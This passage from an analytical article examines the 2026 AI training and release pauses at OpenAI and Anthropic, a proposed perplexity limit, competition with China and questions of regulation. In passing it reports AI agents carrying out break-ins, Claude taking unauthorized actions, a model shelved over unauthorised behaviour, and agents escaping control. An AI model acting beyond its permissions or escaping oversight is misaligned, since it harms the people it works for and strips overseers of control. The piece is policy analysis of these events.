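| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could use written reasoning productively |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown new abilities that OpenAI expects |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki says nobody could have easily foreseen which abilities would appear at each score. This supports his case for stopping before the next range, but it also means a limit at 0.70 isn't based on any known danger.

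The measure covers only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

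Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Models also divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are 10% longer, a model that predicts the same text equally well will score 0.84 instead of 0.76. An independent tester could fix part of this by measuring every model on the same secret text and calculating scores per character rather than per token.

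Altman backed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What companies delayed in 2026

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
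|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | About two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
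| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely |
| November | Anthropic | Public release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed the break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic used its pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it tests models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its work counted as finished.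 The length of the delay therefore depended on results instead of a date.

KTVU reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company learned enough to stop the release without exposing the public to the model. It still kept developing the series, and its measurements in November included a GPT-6.2.

Anthropic wanted to use its six-week delay to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company said no incident caused the delay. Staff moved to this work found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, which UA.News says will make up for some of the lost time.

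During most of these delays, developers could still learn from ordinary use, because customers could still use existing models. The main exception is when a developer keeps a finished model private. The developer can then learn from staff and selected partners, but has to guess what the public would do with the model.

### Would rivals and China pull ahead?

Anthropic delayed a release on its own in 2022. It had finished its first version of Claude that summer but kept it for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that the decision cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei suspected he had made the right choice but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

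Rivals might again ignore a call from Anthropic to slow down. SiliconANGLE reported that the company called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in June 2026. A sceptic told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

A law would deal with competition among American companies better than a company setting an example would. In the race model, the winner doesn't change if every team adds the same precautions. Under such a law, companies could be careful without losing their place if the government could check that they all complied.

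American law doesn't bind Chinese companies, and President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei answers that export controls would protect America's lead and let its companies be more careful. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his proposals: block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and do more to stop companies from copying a model by training on its answers.

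According to WPXI, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. But a thief who took the new model's weights could erase the lead at once. If the lead is nine months, a six-week delay preserves more of the lead on average than no delay if it removes a risk of theft greater than about 15%.

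None of this helps much if the controls fail or the lead is smaller than Amodei thinks. Mowshowitz considers the lead safer than Amodei does and doubts that China would push far beyond the American frontier if American companies slowed down. Neither estimate has been well tested, because American companies have never stopped for long enough.

### Would established companies benefit from the rules?

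In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. But sincere people can also write rules that favour their own company.

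The concern is economically sound because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03%. Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage by applying the rules only to companies that train the most capable models. A start-up would then avoid the cost until it became a direct competitor, though the cost might still discourage it from trying to become one.

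Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft federal bill that he believed the company had helped shape. According to 凤凰网, he said the bill would override stricter state laws and make it too hard for the government to stop dangerous AI. Established companies can gain from weak rules that prevent stronger ones, as well as from strict rules that keep out rivals.

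Amodei's November proposal answers some of this criticism. He wants federal law to set a minimum, leave states free to go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. These terms would also bind Anthropic, but Congress could drop them from the final law. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the plan gives officials great power over AI and says little about who would keep them in check. Courts could limit that power, as could making officials publish their reasons, but both would slow decisions.

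### What would people lose by waiting?

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science. A delay postpones those benefits, and patients who might have gained from them can't recover the lost time. This loss is easier to estimate for a model that is ready for release than for one that nobody has trained.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a week, so a six-week delay would cost $6 billion. If the kind of accident Amodei fears would cost $300 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of one by more than two percentage points. It might do that if the developer used the time to close the route by which agents escape, but not if the developer simply waited.

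Releasing the model to selected users first makes a delayed public release less harmful, because the people with the most to gain can still get it early. Hospitals or security teams might get a model months before the public does. The developer then has to decide who deserves early access, and a company under commercial pressure may choose its biggest customers.

Some critics think a slowdown would be too mild. Representative Greg Casar says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that the United States "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. If no safeguard can control superintelligence, waiting 90 days between generations only postpones the danger. The disagreement is about whether the safety problem can be solved, and changing the length of the delay wouldn't settle it.

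### Do voluntary promises last?

Anthropic had already dropped one promise to pause. According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, concluded that the company now had "no commitments, only statements of intent".

The new promises have a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. But they don't depend on rivals doing the same, and the company has begun to carry them out. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is why he wants a law.

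Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders support AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The White House may still oppose them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. For at least the first months of 2027, any further delay to AI releases will probably depend on the companies' own decisions.

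### Did caution beat commerce?

The delays of 2026 are evidence that companies can hold back releases despite commercial pressure. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Amodei said holding back Mythos probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These are the companies' own estimates, but four months is a long time in an industry where the best model typically leads for seven weeks.

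The pauses after the break-ins are weaker evidence than they look. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and strict new laws, so pausing may have been the best commercial decision as well as the safest. Anthropic's six-week delay is more informative because no incident forced it, although protecting the weights from thieves also protects the company's most valuable asset.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after they began trading. Tech Trenches points out that some funds had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The delay also wasn't new to investors, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus before the record share sale. This suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay from a company with plenty of cash, but it doesn't show how they would react if the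 company started losing customers.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the company probably did move the date. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying a future model costs little revenue this quarter, and the company may lose sales only later, when a rival releases its next model first.

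The delays also can't yet show whether the models became safer. The number of repairs, 18,000, measures how much work Anthropic did, but not how many serious weaknesses remain. Embedded evaluators could help by recording the planned dates, the conditions for resuming and the test results before and after each pause. Their first good chance will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start training or wait longer.
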